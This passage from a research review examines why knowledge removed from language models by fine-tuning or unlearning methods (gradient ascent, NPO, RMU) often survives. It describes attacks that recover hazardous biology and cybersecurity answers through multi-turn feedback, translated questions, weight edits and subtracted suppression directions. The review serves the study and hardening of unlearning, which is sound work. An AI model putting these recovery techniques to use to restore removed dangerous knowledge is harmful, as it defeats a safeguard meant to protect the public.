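Here *μ* is a direction that all keys share, *e* is a random direction specific to one fact, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. In the biographies, the shared part corresponds to wording such as "The hometown of … is", and the individual part corresponds to the person's name.

The first layer of weights turns each key into a hidden state, the network's representation of that fact. When the network trains on a new fact, it also moves the hidden state of every other fact whose key overlaps with the new one. The individual parts of two keys are almost at right angles, so any two keys overlap by about α. The hidden state *h* of an old fact therefore moves at the rate

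d*h*/d*t* ≈ −α × δ

where *t* is training time and δ is the average error gradient of the new facts. The gradient of one fact is the direction in which its hidden state would have to move for its error to grow fastest, and the minus sign means that training goes the opposite way. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact *h* represents, so all the old hidden states move together. This movement is the common shift.

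The shift is large only if the errors on the new facts push the network in the same direction. When the right answers all lie in the second half of the answers, the network at first spreads its guesses about a new person over both halves, so every new fact pushes it towards the second half. The pushes towards particular answers within that half differ from fact to fact and mostly cancel. If the new answers come from both halves, the pushes towards each half also largely cancel, so recall declines without collapsing.

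The network also responds faster to what the new facts have in common than to what is particular to each. The common part of their errors acts on every hidden state with weight α, while the error of a single new fact acts on its own hidden state with weight 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of new facts. In the simulations, α was 0.5 and *n* was 128, so the common part had 64 times the weight. The old facts therefore disappear before the network has learned the new ones.

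The shift raises the scores of second-half answers on all the old questions at once. These answers then outscore group A's right answers, but group B is largely unaffected because its right answers are in the second half.

### Why the shift goes into reverse

Normalisation steps in transformers rescale each hidden state to a fixed length, so if the shared part grows, the individual part must shrink. This helps with the new facts at first, because their individual parts still point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the right answers, the shift suppresses them, and further training reduces the shift.

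Palit and colleagues express this in an equation for *s*, the length of the common shift:

d*s*/d*t* = α√*N* × σ(σ*g* − *sm*) / (*s*² + σ²)^(3/2)

*N* is the number of values in a hidden state, and σ is the length of its individual part before rescaling. The shared margin *g* is how much the shared direction favours the right answers over the network's current predictions, averaged over the new facts. The individual margin *m* is the same average for the individual parts. The equation assumes *s* and σ are the same for all the new facts.

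Everything outside the brackets is positive, so the shift grows when σ*g* − *sm* is positive and shrinks when it is negative. At the start, *g* is positive and makes the shift grow. Soon *g* drops to almost zero, because the shift can move predictions into the second half but cannot pick out an answer there. By then *m* is negative, since the network is confidently wrong about the new facts, so −*sm* keeps the shift growing. When the individual parts begin to point to the right answers, *m* turns positive and the same term shrinks the shift.

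Without normalisation, the equation reduces to d*s*/d*t* = α*g*, which has no term to reverse the shift. As this predicts, the simulated network's old facts collapsed and never returned. With normalisation, a fuller version of the equation that doesn't assume equal lengths matched the measured shift to within 1% of its range.

Recovery is incomplete because the force that reverses the shift fades as the errors on the new facts disappear. The last layer of weights also keeps some of its bias towards the new answers. Each new fact also moves the hidden states of the old facts slightly, by a different amount for each old fact. No term in the equations reverses these movements, so they accumulate, and this is the slow erosion. When the simulated network got a group A fact wrong, it gave the answer for the new fact with the most similar key about twice as often as the answer for a random new fact.

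The explanation also predicts that the collapse should end when the model has learned enough about the new facts, however many steps that takes. In the transformer, changing the learning rate and the number of examples per step moved the lowest point from step 34 to step 100, but the model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. That percentage depends on the size of the new set. With only 125 new people, the model had learned 89% of the new facts before the old ones began to return.

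### Taking the shift away

If the common shift causes the collapse, removing it should restore recall. For each attribute, Palit and colleagues calculated the average change in the transformer's answer scores across group A and subtracted it from each person's scores. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. In the version with feed-forward layers, recall at the lowest point rose from 53% to 99%. The subtraction is the same for everyone in the group, so it adds no information about which person goes with which answer. That information must have survived in the weights.

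Results from the simple network also support the idea that held-out facts return because retraining reverses a shift they share. When the researchers mixed 16 of the 128 old facts into the training on new ones, recall of the other 112 was 50% at its lowest point, compared with 17% without the mixing. By the end of training, the gap had narrowed to 62% versus 54%, because practising some facts does little to stop the others from eroding. Practising a single fact had almost no effect, since the network soon got it right through its individual part and stopped correcting the shift.

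The researchers then studied OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. They tracked 422 facts from its pretraining, such as where companies have their headquarters, and the model recalled 87% of them. In one run they fine-tuned it on invented people with random employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages. In another they used real products whose manufacturers the model could not name. No new answer began with the same token (the unit of text a model predicts) as the answer to a tracked fact.

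Recall of the old facts rose to about 93% before it began to collapse. The model had initially got 54 of them wrong. For 47 of these, it ranked the right answer above the other possible answers but below some continuation of the sentence that wasn't a possible answer. Training on sentences that state facts made such continuations less likely, and every fact that the model newly got right was one of the 47.

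The researchers edited the weights instead, because people ask about old facts in many wordings, which left no single set of hidden states from which to subtract an average. For each of 112 weight matrices, they took the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights and split it into components, each of which responds to one direction of input and writes to one direction of output. They removed the largest component, which accounted for about 15% of the squared size of a typical update. As a control, they removed a random component of the same size.

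| Fine-tuned on | Old facts, unedited | Old facts, largest component removed | Old facts, random component removed | New facts, unedited | New facts, largest component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people, step 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people, step 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products, step 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products, step 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

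Removing the largest component restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random one restored none. But the edit also lowered recall of the new facts, so it might only have returned the model to an earlier stage of training. To check, Palit and colleagues compared the edited and unedited models at points where they knew equally many new facts. In the run on real products, when both knew 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the unedited model 73%. When both knew 66%, the edited model recalled 79% and the unedited model 72%. The edit therefore did more than return the model to an earlier stage, though its advantage was smaller when the models knew more of the new facts.

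### Invented people and real products

The old facts partly recovered without any edit only when the new facts were about invented people. An invented person's employer can't be guessed from their name, so the shared direction can move the model toward the right set of answers but can't help it choose among them. The model has to learn each fact separately, and the shift then interferes with that learning.

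A product's name hints at what kind of company makes it. A car model, for example, suggests a carmaker. The shared direction therefore keeps helping the model choose the right manufacturer, and training creates no pressure to reverse the shift. Recall of the old facts kept falling even after the model had learned every new one.

By step 400, recall had dropped from 87% to 55%, but most of the lost facts were still there. Removing one component of each update brought recall back to 79%, recovering three-quarters of the loss. A long, steady decline in recall with no sign of recovery can therefore look like erasure even when most of the knowledge is only hidden.

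The explanation has weaker evidence than the edit. Palit and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one pretrained model and that the people and products differ in ways other than how informative their names are. They also describe their simple network as deliberately extreme and expect recovery through normalisation to be weaker on real data. In OLMo, recall had risen only from 28% to 38% by step 400.

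### Two timescales in an artificial grammar

Palit and colleagues followed facts that the new training replaced with other facts. Luo and colleagues instead removed material and added nothing. Their artificial grammar starts from a single symbol and builds a sequence of 16 symbols in four rounds. In each round, every symbol expands into a pair of symbols. In the main experiment, each symbol had six possible pairs, which act as synonyms. They pretrained a small transformer on the full grammar, then deleted half of the pairs for every symbol and fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only the remaining pairs. These sequences omitted the deleted rules but did not contradict them.

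At the start, half the expansions in the sequences the model generated used deleted rules. This share soon fell almost to zero. It fell first for the lowest-level rules, which produce neighbouring symbols in the final sequence, and last for the highest-level rule, which joins the sequence's two halves.

To see whether the model still represented the deleted rules, Luo and colleagues replaced one expansion in an input with a deleted synonym and compared the hidden states before and after. The hidden states stayed almost identical long after the model had stopped using the deleted rules in its own output. The model could also still predict what came next in text written with those rules. The hidden states began to diverge, and the predictions began to fail, only after orders of magnitude more training. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call a loss in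 a network's outputs shallow forgetting and a loss in its internal features deep forgetting. In the grammar experiment, shallow forgetting happened long before deep forgetting.

The two losses also depended differently on the learning rate η:

time until the model stops using the deleted rules ∝ 1/η

time until it loses their representations ∝ 1/η²

Tripling the learning rate, η, hid facts about three times as soon and eroded them about nine times as soon. The optimiser, which turns gradients into updates, moves each weight by roughly η at every step. If successive steps point the same way, a weight travels about η*t* in *t* steps, so it takes about *D*/η steps to cover a distance *D*. If the steps point in random directions, they partly cancel and the weight travels only about η√*t*, so covering the same distance takes about *D*²/η² steps. The hiding therefore fits a steady push from the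 training data, and the erosion fits an accumulation of random noise.

Luo and colleagues checked this by changing the training objective so that it stopped lowering the probability of symbols that were already very unlikely. Use of the deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the representations of those rules deteriorated on the same schedule as before, so continued suppression did not cause the deterioration.

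Weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, can make the representations disappear sooner. With strength λ, it pulls the weights towards zero over about 1/(ηλ) steps. If noise would take longer than this to destroy the representations, they disappear in about 1/(ηλ) steps instead. Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values rather than zero delayed the loss of the representations, and a strong enough pull prevented it. Neither setting changed how quickly the model stopped using the deleted rules. In Stone and Jupp's linear networks, random drift and decay had opposite effects on held-out items, but here both destroyed the representations if they continued long enough.

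The same order of events appeared in a model with 34 million weights trained on passages that mixed English and French sentences. Well before step 100 of fine-tuning on English alone, the model stopped writing French, but its representations of French sentences deteriorated only after that. Results were similar for English and Turkish. Luo and colleagues removed particular formatting styles from larger models for writing code, and saw this delay between the two losses only in some cases.

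### When relearning takes longer than learning

Luo and colleagues also measured relearning. They took models saved at different stages of fine-tuning, trained them on the full grammar again, and counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the expansions at each level, close to the normal 50%. For comparison, they trained the same network from random weights.

Before the representations had deteriorated, the model relearned the rules at the upper three levels faster than the new network learned them, and the advantage was greatest at the top. This is the savings effect in the first prediction. After the representations had gone, the model relearned only the highest-level rules faster than the new network learned them, and it took longer to relearn the others than the new network took to learn them from scratch.

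The lowest-level rules took longer to relearn than to learn at every stage, so their savings on Ebbinghaus's scale were negative. This happened even when the model still represented the rules almost perfectly, so slow relearning does not prove that knowledge was erased.

The likely reason is that relearning has to undo the suppression first. The lowest-level rules only determine which symbols can stand next to each other, and an untrained network learns them in very few steps. It starts by giving each of the grammar's 24 symbols a probability of about 4%. The fine-tuned model has learned to make certain symbols very unlikely. If it gives one of them a probability of one in a million, retraining has to raise this about 40,000-fold to reach the untrained network's starting point.

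The longer the fine-tuning had lasted, the longer relearning took. Relearning time began to increase while the representations were still almost intact and the deleted rules were becoming less probable. It therefore includes both reversing the suppression and rebuilding whatever is missing, and a count of steps cannot separate the two. The same problem could affect tests of gradient ascent and NPO, which deliberately make the old answers less likely.

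Fast relearning has a second possible explanation. The fine-tuned model already knew the retained half of the grammar well, whereas the network with random weights had never learned it. Knowing how the retained rules combine symbols may have helped the fine-tuned model relearn the deleted ones, especially at the upper levels. This could explain why the highest-level rules kept their advantage after the representations of deleted lower-level rules had disappeared. A better baseline would be a network trained only on the retained rules.

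The experiment with English and French had such a baseline, a model trained only on English. After 100 steps of fine-tuning on English, the bilingual model relearned French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, it took nearly as long as the English-only model, which learned French faster than a network with random weights. In this case, slow relearning coincided with damaged representations. Both relearning results are preliminary because the grammar test used one seed and the bilingual test used one fine-tuning run for each language.

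### What this adds to the older account of forgetting

Like the savings researchers, Greeno, James and Dapolito (1971), in *A Cognitive Interpretation of Negative Transfer and Forgetting of Paired Associates*, treated forgetting mainly as a loss of access. They found "no compelling reasons" to assume that people lose stored items when they learn a second list, and argued that the second list suppresses or partly breaks down the system for retrieving the first. They also described, but doubted, an older idea that a selector makes a whole set of responses more or less available at once. The common shift works much like that selector, since it hides a whole set of answers and leaves the individual links largely intact. Researchers can measure and remove this shift in a network.

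People's memories can also recover without practice. In *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects*, Cox, Kelley and colleagues (2026) taught people pairs such as "knee–bone" and then changed the second word, as in "knee–bend". The new pairs interfered with recall of the old ones on an immediate test, but not on a test a day later. This resembles the collapse and recovery in a network, but the causes must differ because a network's weights do not change when it isn't being trained. The network's old facts returned only because training on the new ones continued.

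The kind of interference differs too. Cox and colleagues compared the changed pairs with control pairs in which both words were new, so they measured competition between two answers to the same cue. Palit and colleagues' new facts were all about new people or products, which makes them similar to the control pairs, yet recall of the old facts still collapsed. In the networks, one whole set of answers competed with another.

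The older account is less informative about how hidden memories eventually disappear. In both of these studies, slow changes damaged the stored knowledge itself, so fast relearning should last only for a limited time. How long depends on the learning rate, weight decay and length of training, and a savings score taken at one moment cannot show how much time is left.

Both studies examined ordinary fine-tuning, so applying them to deliberate unlearning is an inference, though a plausible one. Unlearning runs are usually short, and Luo and colleagues suggest that models whose suppressed abilities can still be recovered are at the stage between the two losses. The shared movement that Xiao and colleagues measured in Llama during unlearning also resembles the common shift. But methods that target the forget set may do more specific damage than fine-tuning on new facts. A developer who has kept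 the original weights could test the inference by removing the largest component of the unlearning update and checking whether the forgotten facts return.

Continuing to fine-tune until the representations wear away would be a poor way to erase dangerous knowledge. If noise causes the damage, it should also affect any other knowledge that the training text does not keep in use, and no retain set covers everything a language model knows.

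## Unlearned answers return when the context changes

Most of the recoveries described so far took further training. Renewal, the third prediction, needs only a change of context.

### Extinguished fear in a different cage

In the standard experiment, a rat learns in one cage that a shock follows a tone. The experimenters then play the tone without the shock in a second cage until the rat stops reacting, a process called extinction. When they return the rat to the first cage and play the tone, the fear returns without any more shocks. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes a control group that stays in one cage throughout, so the passage of time cannot explain the difference between the groups.

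More extinction trials do not prevent this renewal. In one experiment reviewed in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (Bouton, 2002), rats received eight pairings and then heard the tone alone 84 times. Their fear was gone after about 20 of those trials, but even after all 84 it returned when they were put back in the original cage. Other researchers found renewal after more than 160 trials, and found that it was no weaker after 100 trials than after 20.

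Bouton concludes that extinction leaves the original learning intact and adds new learning. The tone then has two meanings, like the word "Fire!", which means one thing in a cinema and another at a shooting range. The new learning depends much more on its context than the original does. In one study, rats that had learned to press a lever for drugs pressed just as much in a new box, so the original learning had transferred fully. After extinction in the new box, the rats resumed pressing when they returned to the old one, so the extinction had not transferred back.

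Renewal is strongest in the place where the animal first learned the response. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* found renewal reliably when rats returned to that place, but only in some rats when the test was in a third place. Leaving the place of extinction is therefore not always enough to bring the response back.

A renewal test, unlike a savings test, involves no new teaching, but the two effects may be connected. Bouton suggests that new pairings of tone and shock can remind the animal of the original training, so fast relearning is partly renewal. Relearning can also be slower than first learning when the setting keeps reminding the animal of extinction, even if other tests show that the original memory survived. Luo and colleagues' grammar model was similarly slow to relearn rules it still represented.

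### Reworded questions

If unlearning works like extinction, then unlearning done in one format or language should be less effective in others. A fair test needs a context in which the model could answer correctly before unlearning. Otherwise, a wrong answer afterwards may only mean that the knowledge never carried over to that context.

A new wording is the smallest change of context, and the evidence on its effect conflicts. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) reports that models usually forget a fact in the form used for unlearning but largely keep it in equivalent forms. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) found that models made many errors on the questions used for unlearning and far fewer on differently phrased ones. Forgetting was also stronger for true-or-false questions than for multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions.

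However, *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that Yi-6B, after unlearning by gradient ascent, recovered none of the forgotten answers when researchers paraphrased the questions. A jailbreak prefix and five worked examples from the forget set did not bring them back either.

Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, ran a larger test with the same result. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on facts about events that happened after its release, such as Hurricane Helene. They taught and unlearned each fact with one wording of the question, then tested it with three more. Across six unlearning methods, the new wordings changed scores on the forgotten facts by −3.7 to +1.6 percentage points, so rewording the question rarely recovered anything.

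This test may have been too hard for renewal to show up. New wordings lowered scores by up to 20.7 points even on facts the model was supposed to keep. Knowledge taught with a single wording was tied to that wording, unlike the rats' lever pressing, which transferred fully to a new box. Facts from pretraining would be a better test because they have usually appeared in many wordings.

### Telling a model that it is wrong

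Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, kept the question the same and changed the conversation around it. They used versions of Llama 3 8B and Zephyr-7B that had unlearned hazardous biology, and tested them on multiple-choice questions with four options. After the model's first answer, they responded in one of three ways:

- They asked it to reconsider, without saying whether it was right.
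- If it was wrong, they told it so and asked again.
- If it was wrong, they told it so and also barred it from repeating its first choice.

The table gives the results for Llama. The last column covers only the questions that the model first got wrong.

| Llama 3 8B | First answer | Asked to reconsider | Told it was wrong | First choice barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.9% | 65.5% | 83.0% | 48.9% |
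| Gradient difference | 25.7% | 48.0% | 72.0% | 66.8% |
| NPO with a retain set | 25.4% | 52.8% | 70.9% | 61.0% |
| RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% | 31.9% | 36.8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | about 50% | 33% |

After unlearning with gradient difference, telling the model that it was wrong raised its score from 26% to 72%. Guessing could account for about 25 of those 46 points, because the feedback rules out one of the four options and a random choice among the other three would correct a third of the 74% of answers that were wrong. The remaining gain of about 21 points is evidence of hidden knowledge.

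When its first choice was ruled out, the same model picked the right answer from the remaining three options 66.8% of the time, twice the rate for guessing. The original model, choosing from four options, had scored 66.9% on the full set of questions. Choosing from three is a little easier, but by this measure the model still had most of the knowledge.

Asking the model to reconsider is the cleanest of the three tests because the request gives no information about the answer. The request raised the score from 25.7% to 48.0%. The model changed only about a quarter of its answers, so nearly nine in ten of the changes must have gone from wrong to right. The original model did not benefit from the same request, which rules out a general advantage from a second attempt. The effect was weaker elsewhere. Zephyr's score after unlearning with gradient difference rose from 25.5% to 32.7%, and the score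 of a version of Llama that had unlearned cybersecurity rose from 24.8% to 27.7%.

Gradient difference had also damaged much more than biology. Llama's score on the general MMLU questions had dropped from 57.4% to 26.8%, barely above guessing. The model seems to have lost most of its ability to answer multiple-choice questions on any subject. The request to reconsider may therefore have restored that ability rather than access to biology in particular, though in either case the biology had survived in the weights. Running the self-correction test on MMLU would have distinguished the two explanations, but Pan and Wang did not do this.

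### Stability or rigidity in RMU

The RMU model barely responded to any of the three prompts. When told that it was wrong, it changed only 17.6% of its wrong answers, compared with 90.3% for the model unlearned with gradient difference. Pan and Wang argue that this stability may reflect rigid behaviour rather than deeper erasure. If so, the prompts cannot reveal whether the model retains the unlearned answers.

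Their cybersecurity results show that a model can rarely change its answers and still have the knowledge. After gradient difference, Llama changed only 8.8% of its wrong answers when told they were wrong, and its score rose from 24.8% to 31.0%. By this test it looked about as stable as RMU. But when the researchers barred its first choice, it picked the right answer 52.7% of the time.

The RMU model also scored close to guessing when its first choice was barred. It was right 36.8% of the time on biology and 34.6% on cybersecurity, where guessing would give 33%. Simple repetition cannot explain these scores, because the model had to choose a new answer. A fixed preference for certain letters still could. If the model picks one letter regardless of the question, and another when the first is unavailable, it will score close to guessing however much it knows.

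RMU left Llama's general knowledge almost intact, with a score of 55.2% on MMLU. This score fell to 22.95% when the model was first given five questions about either biology or cybersecurity, whether or not those questions were multiple-choice. Identical scores in all four conditions suggest that the model was answering every MMLU question with the same letter.

RMU's low scores in conversation suggest that a change of context alone does not recover the knowledge RMU hides. They do not mean that RMU erases this knowledge, because Deeb and Roger recovered most facts from Llama after RMU by retraining the model on other facts.

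Pan and Wang also strengthened gradient ascent and NPO by raising the learning rate. Stronger unlearning reduced recovery, but the models also stopped changing their answers in response to feedback. A developer who tuned a method until it passed the self-correction test could therefore end up with a model that still contained the knowledge but no longer responded to feedback.

### After a conversation about something else

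In a second experiment, Pan and Wang held a short conversation with the model before asking the test question. A program asked five questions, confirmed each right answer and corrected each wrong one. The conversations differed in topic and format:

- biology in multiple-choice format, which matched the test in both respects
- biology in open questions, which matched only the topic
- sociology in multiple-choice format, which matched only the format
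- sociology in open questions, which matched neither

| Model | No conversation | Biology, multiple-choice | Biology, open | Sociology, multiple-choice | Sociology, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 67.3% | 73.9% | 73.1% | 69.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama, gradient difference | 26.5% | 31.0% | 31.0% | 30.8% | 30.3% |
| Llama, RMU | 27.2% | 24.7% | 24.7% | 28.6% | 28.0% |
| Zephyr, original | 62.5% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
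| Zephyr, gradient difference | 25.5% | 32.9% | 28.6% | 31.0% | 26.6% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.0% | 25.3% | 26.5% | 29.9% | 30.0% |

These gains are much smaller than those from self-correction. The largest was from 25.0% to 35.0%, for Zephyr unlearned with a version of NPO. The original models also improved after a conversation. For Llama, biology questions in the same format raised the original model's score by 6.6 points and the gradient-difference model's by 4.5, so the latter gain may not come from recovering forgotten knowledge.

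The unlearned Zephyr model gained more than the original did, and format mattered more than topic. Sociology questions in the test's multiple-choice format raised its score by 5.5 points, while open questions about biology raised it by 3.1. This agrees with Yoon and colleagues' finding that sentence form can matter more than topic in retraining. But the sociology questions also raised the model's MMLU score from 24.7% to 32.4%, so much of the apparent recovery could again come from the model getting better at answering multiple-choice questions.

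The conversations also supplied correct answers, since the program confirmed or corrected every reply. Pan and Wang tested how much this mattered by giving the models five questions with correct answers and no conversation. On multiple-choice biology questions, these examples helped Llama more than the conversation had, raising its score after gradient difference to 34.6%, compared with 31.0% after the conversation. Seeing correct answers is therefore enough to explain the gain when the examples match the test's format. Five answers can show a model that the task calls for a real answer, though they can't teach it the rest of the biology test.

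On open questions, seeing correct answers in the prompt explains less of the recovery. After NPO, Llama's score rose from 25.3% to 31.0% following a conversation about biology, but only to 25.8% when it saw the same kind of questions with the answers filled in. Something else about the conversation must have helped, perhaps the corrections themselves. Correct answers in the prompt can't explain the self-correction results, because those prompts never gave the right answer.

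### Renewal inside a prompt

Information left in the prompt can also produce renewal, even when the weights hold no hidden knowledge. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, reproduced the rat experiment inside the input of small transformers. The prompt paired a cue with an outcome alongside one context marker, then presented the cue without the outcome alongside a second marker. The response returned when the first marker did. In models with standard attention, which gives the model access to every earlier part of its input, renewal was 38.8% with one layer and 43.8% with two. Both figures exclude any response that the marker and the cue would produce separately.

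Renewal occurs because the original examples are still in the prompt, and the first marker leads the model back to them. The weights do not change at any stage. Qiao also tested models that compress the prompt into a single memory and correct it after each example, so that extinction overwrites the earlier association. Of 21 such models, 18 showed no renewal.

In an unlearning test, renewal is evidence about the model's weights only if the forgotten answers appear nowhere in the conversation. If a user pastes a forgotten fact into a chat and the model later repeats it, the repetition doesn't show whether the weights still hold that fact.

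### Asking in another language

Translating a question changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning. *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) found that unlearning in one language mostly affected that language, with some transfer between similar languages such as English and French.

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) separately varied the languages of learning, unlearning and testing, as renewal researchers vary cages. They translated the facts about TOFU's invented authors into four more languages and taught them to Qwen2.5-7B. They then trained the model to answer questions about two of these authors with phrases such as "I'm not sure". In one experiment, the model had learned the facts in English, Chinese and Russian. The scores, out of 100, measure how closely its answers matched the truth.

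| Language of unlearning | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese | Asked in Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 97 | 87 |
| English | 4 | 88 | 83 |
| Chinese | 87 | 10 | 85 |
| Russian | 88 | 92 | 24 |

A developer who unlearned the facts in English and tested only in English would have seen almost complete forgetting, even though the model still answered nearly every question in Chinese. In the terms of human memory research, the facts remained available, and even accessible to anyone who asked in another language.

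It is less certain that this is renewal. A model that had learned the facts only in English scored just 14 when asked in Chinese, so the high Chinese score in the table must come largely from training in Chinese. Unlearning in English may never have affected what the model learned from that training, in which case the answers survived because the model had learned them more than once.

Other results make it unlikely that facts are stored completely separately for each language. When asked in German, the model taught in English scored 61 points higher if told to reply in English than if it replied in German. It could retrieve facts learned in English from a German question, and its main difficulty was expressing them in German. Unlearning in one language could also lower scores in another. A model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored 99 in Turkish before unlearning in English and 44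 afterwards, even though it could hardly answer the questions in English to begin with.

The script may matter too. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, made Llama 3 unlearn TOFU facts in English. The model passed the benchmark's forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi written in its own script. The test checks whether the model's answers resemble those of a model that never learned the facts, so failing does not always mean the facts have returned. In the same paper, models ruined by gradient ascent also failed.

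### When forgetting spreads too far

Shao and colleagues found almost the opposite of Xiang and colleagues' result. On average, answers unlearned in one language did not return in others. They taught Llama 3.1 the facts in ten languages, then unlearned them in one language at a time. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by overlap with the wording of the correct answer. The score was 0.766 before unlearning and 0.208 for a model that had never learned the facts. After unlearning in one language, the average score in the other nine was between 0.044 and 0.164, depending on the method.

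But the unlearning also damaged facts that the model was supposed to keep. In other languages, the score on these facts fell from 0.763 to between 0.047 and 0.433, even with methods that had preserved them well in the language used for unlearning. The low scores on forgotten facts could therefore come from general damage in those languages, which would mask any renewal.

The averages also have exceptions. After gradient difference in Bengali, the model still scored 0.519 on the forgotten facts in English, but after gradient difference in English, it scored 0.009 in Bengali. Like extinction in the drug study, unlearning in one context did not fully carry over to another, but here the carryover depended heavily on which language was used for unlearning.

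The strength of the unlearning may explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Xiang and colleagues removed two authors at a time, with 20 questions about each. Shao and colleagues drew on a benchmark of 800 pairs of facts and used learning rates two to ten times as high. Light unlearning may affect only the language it was done in, while heavy unlearning damages abilities that all the languages share.

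### A suppression signal shared across languages

Xiang and colleagues also restored answers without retraining or changing the language. They took a copy of the model from before unlearning and made it unlearn different authors. They measured how this second unlearning shifted the internal representations of English questions at each layer. Finally, they subtracted that shift from the first unlearned model's representations as it answered questions about the authors it had unlearned.

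This shift recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Google's Gemma 2 9B. Random shifts of the same size recovered much less. The researchers computed the shift without using any of the forgotten facts, so it could not have supplied the answers. However, they used the forgotten questions to choose its strength, so these figures are the most this attack could recover. An attacker without those questions might recover less.

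The shift came from English questions, but subtracting it also restored answers in the other languages, especially Chinese. Xiang and colleagues conclude that unlearning adds a general suppression signal that the languages share. This signal resembles the common shift that Palit and colleagues removed from models after ordinary fine-tuning.

A shared signal seems hard to reconcile with the model that forgot in English but still answered in Chinese. Bouton's account of extinction offers one way to explain both. The suppression may work the same way in every language, while the wording of the question determines whether it is triggered. Xiang and colleagues did not test this directly. They could do so by comparing the signal's strength when the same forgotten fact is requested in the language of unlearning and in a language where the model still answers.

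## Unlearning aimed at internal representations

The classic models of forgetting do not target particular weights. In Stone and Jupp's networks, the weights drift at random or shrink together, and in Hinton and Plaut's network, new learning shifts them as a side effect. An engineer who makes a language model unlearn something can choose what to change inside it, so predictions that assume untargeted damage may not apply.

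The classic theory already suggests this, since Stone and Jupp got opposite results from drift and decay. The same mathematics shows how much a deliberate choice of direction can matter. Suppose that, in a linear network, half of each input's squared length lies along a direction that all the facts share and half along a direction of its own. An engineer can lower the output for one fact by 1 unit by moving the weights 1.4 units along either the shared direction or the fact's own direction. If the network then relearns 100 other facts, it regains about 99% of the lost output for the original fact in the first case and none in the second.

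### How RMU works

As a model reads a text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. This list, *h*(*t*), is the token's representation at that layer. RMU starts by drawing a random direction *u* and fixing a length *c*. It then adjusts the weights to reduce two quantities, here written for one chosen layer:

forget loss = sum of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c* × *u*‖² over the tokens of the forget set

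retain loss = sum of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖² over the tokens of the retain set

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the representation in the original model, which the layer would reproduce exactly on the retain set if the retain loss reached zero. If the forget loss reached zero, every token of the forget set would have the same representation, so the later layers could not distinguish one question from another.

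RMU works on selected middle layers, so a fact can survive in the layers around them. It also uses the same target for every forget text, so much of the change is the same for all the facts. Dang and colleagues attacked several methods related to RMU by editing the weights. Orthogonalisation, which stops the weights from writing along a chosen direction, and pruning, which deletes selected weights, both substantially restored the forgotten knowledge. Neither edit trains the model on answers, so the knowledge must already have been in the model, which agrees with the recovery that Deeb and Roger found after retraining.

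### Dominant and minor components

Xiao and colleagues explain this kind of recovery by how representations vary. For each of the 32 layers in Llama 3.1 8B, they collected the representations of every token in the forget set and subtracted their average. The first principal component is the direction in which the resulting values vary most. Each later component, up to the 4,096th, is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. The first few components, which account for most of the variation, are called dominant, and the rest are called minor.

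Dominant components tend to carry features that many texts share, such as topic and grammar, while minor ones carry more of what is particular to one text. Unlearning mostly changes the dominant components. In a roughly linear model, the average squared movement along a component is proportional to the variance along it, so a component with 100 times the variance moves ten times as far. Xiao and colleagues found this pattern with gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, and with forget sets of different sizes.

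Retraining also reverses movement fastest along the dominant components. On that argument alone, a patient attacker would eventually reverse the rest too, but Xiao and colleagues give a reason why patience may not be enough. Each retraining update averages the corrections from a batch of *B* examples. If a share ρ of the variation along a component is common to texts on the same subject, the ratio of useful signal to noise in that average is roughly

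√(*B*ρ / (1 − ρ))

With 16 examples in a batch, the ratio is 12 when ρ is 0.9 but only 0.4 when ρ is 0.01. Retraining on other facts therefore gives a clear correction along a shared direction and almost none along a direction specific to one missing fact. This argument concerns an attacker who has only the other facts, and it does not show that the weights no longer contain the missing fact.

### Moving the change into minor components

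Minor component unlearning (MCU), the method that Xiao and colleagues built on this idea, adds one step to existing methods. Before computing the forget loss, it removes from each representation the part that lies along the average direction and the top *K* − 1 dominant components:

*P*(*h*) = *h* − Σ (*h* · *v*ₖ) *v*ₖ

Each *v*ₖ is one of the *K* removed directions. For RMU, the forget loss becomes the sum of ‖*P*(*h*(*t*)) − *c* × *u*‖². Changing the dominant part of *h* no longer affects this loss.

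Xiao and colleagues also applied MCU to MLP breaking, which turns a layer's output away from its original direction instead of towards a random one. They combined it with an earlier technique called CIR, which strips common components out of the weight updates. They also tried replacing MCU with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which searches for weights that can change slightly with little effect on the model's behaviour. They used Deeb and Roger's test, with up to 100 passes of retraining. The table gives accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, measured as the average probability of the right answer, so guessing scores 25%.

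| Method | WMDP, cybersecurity | WMDP, biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
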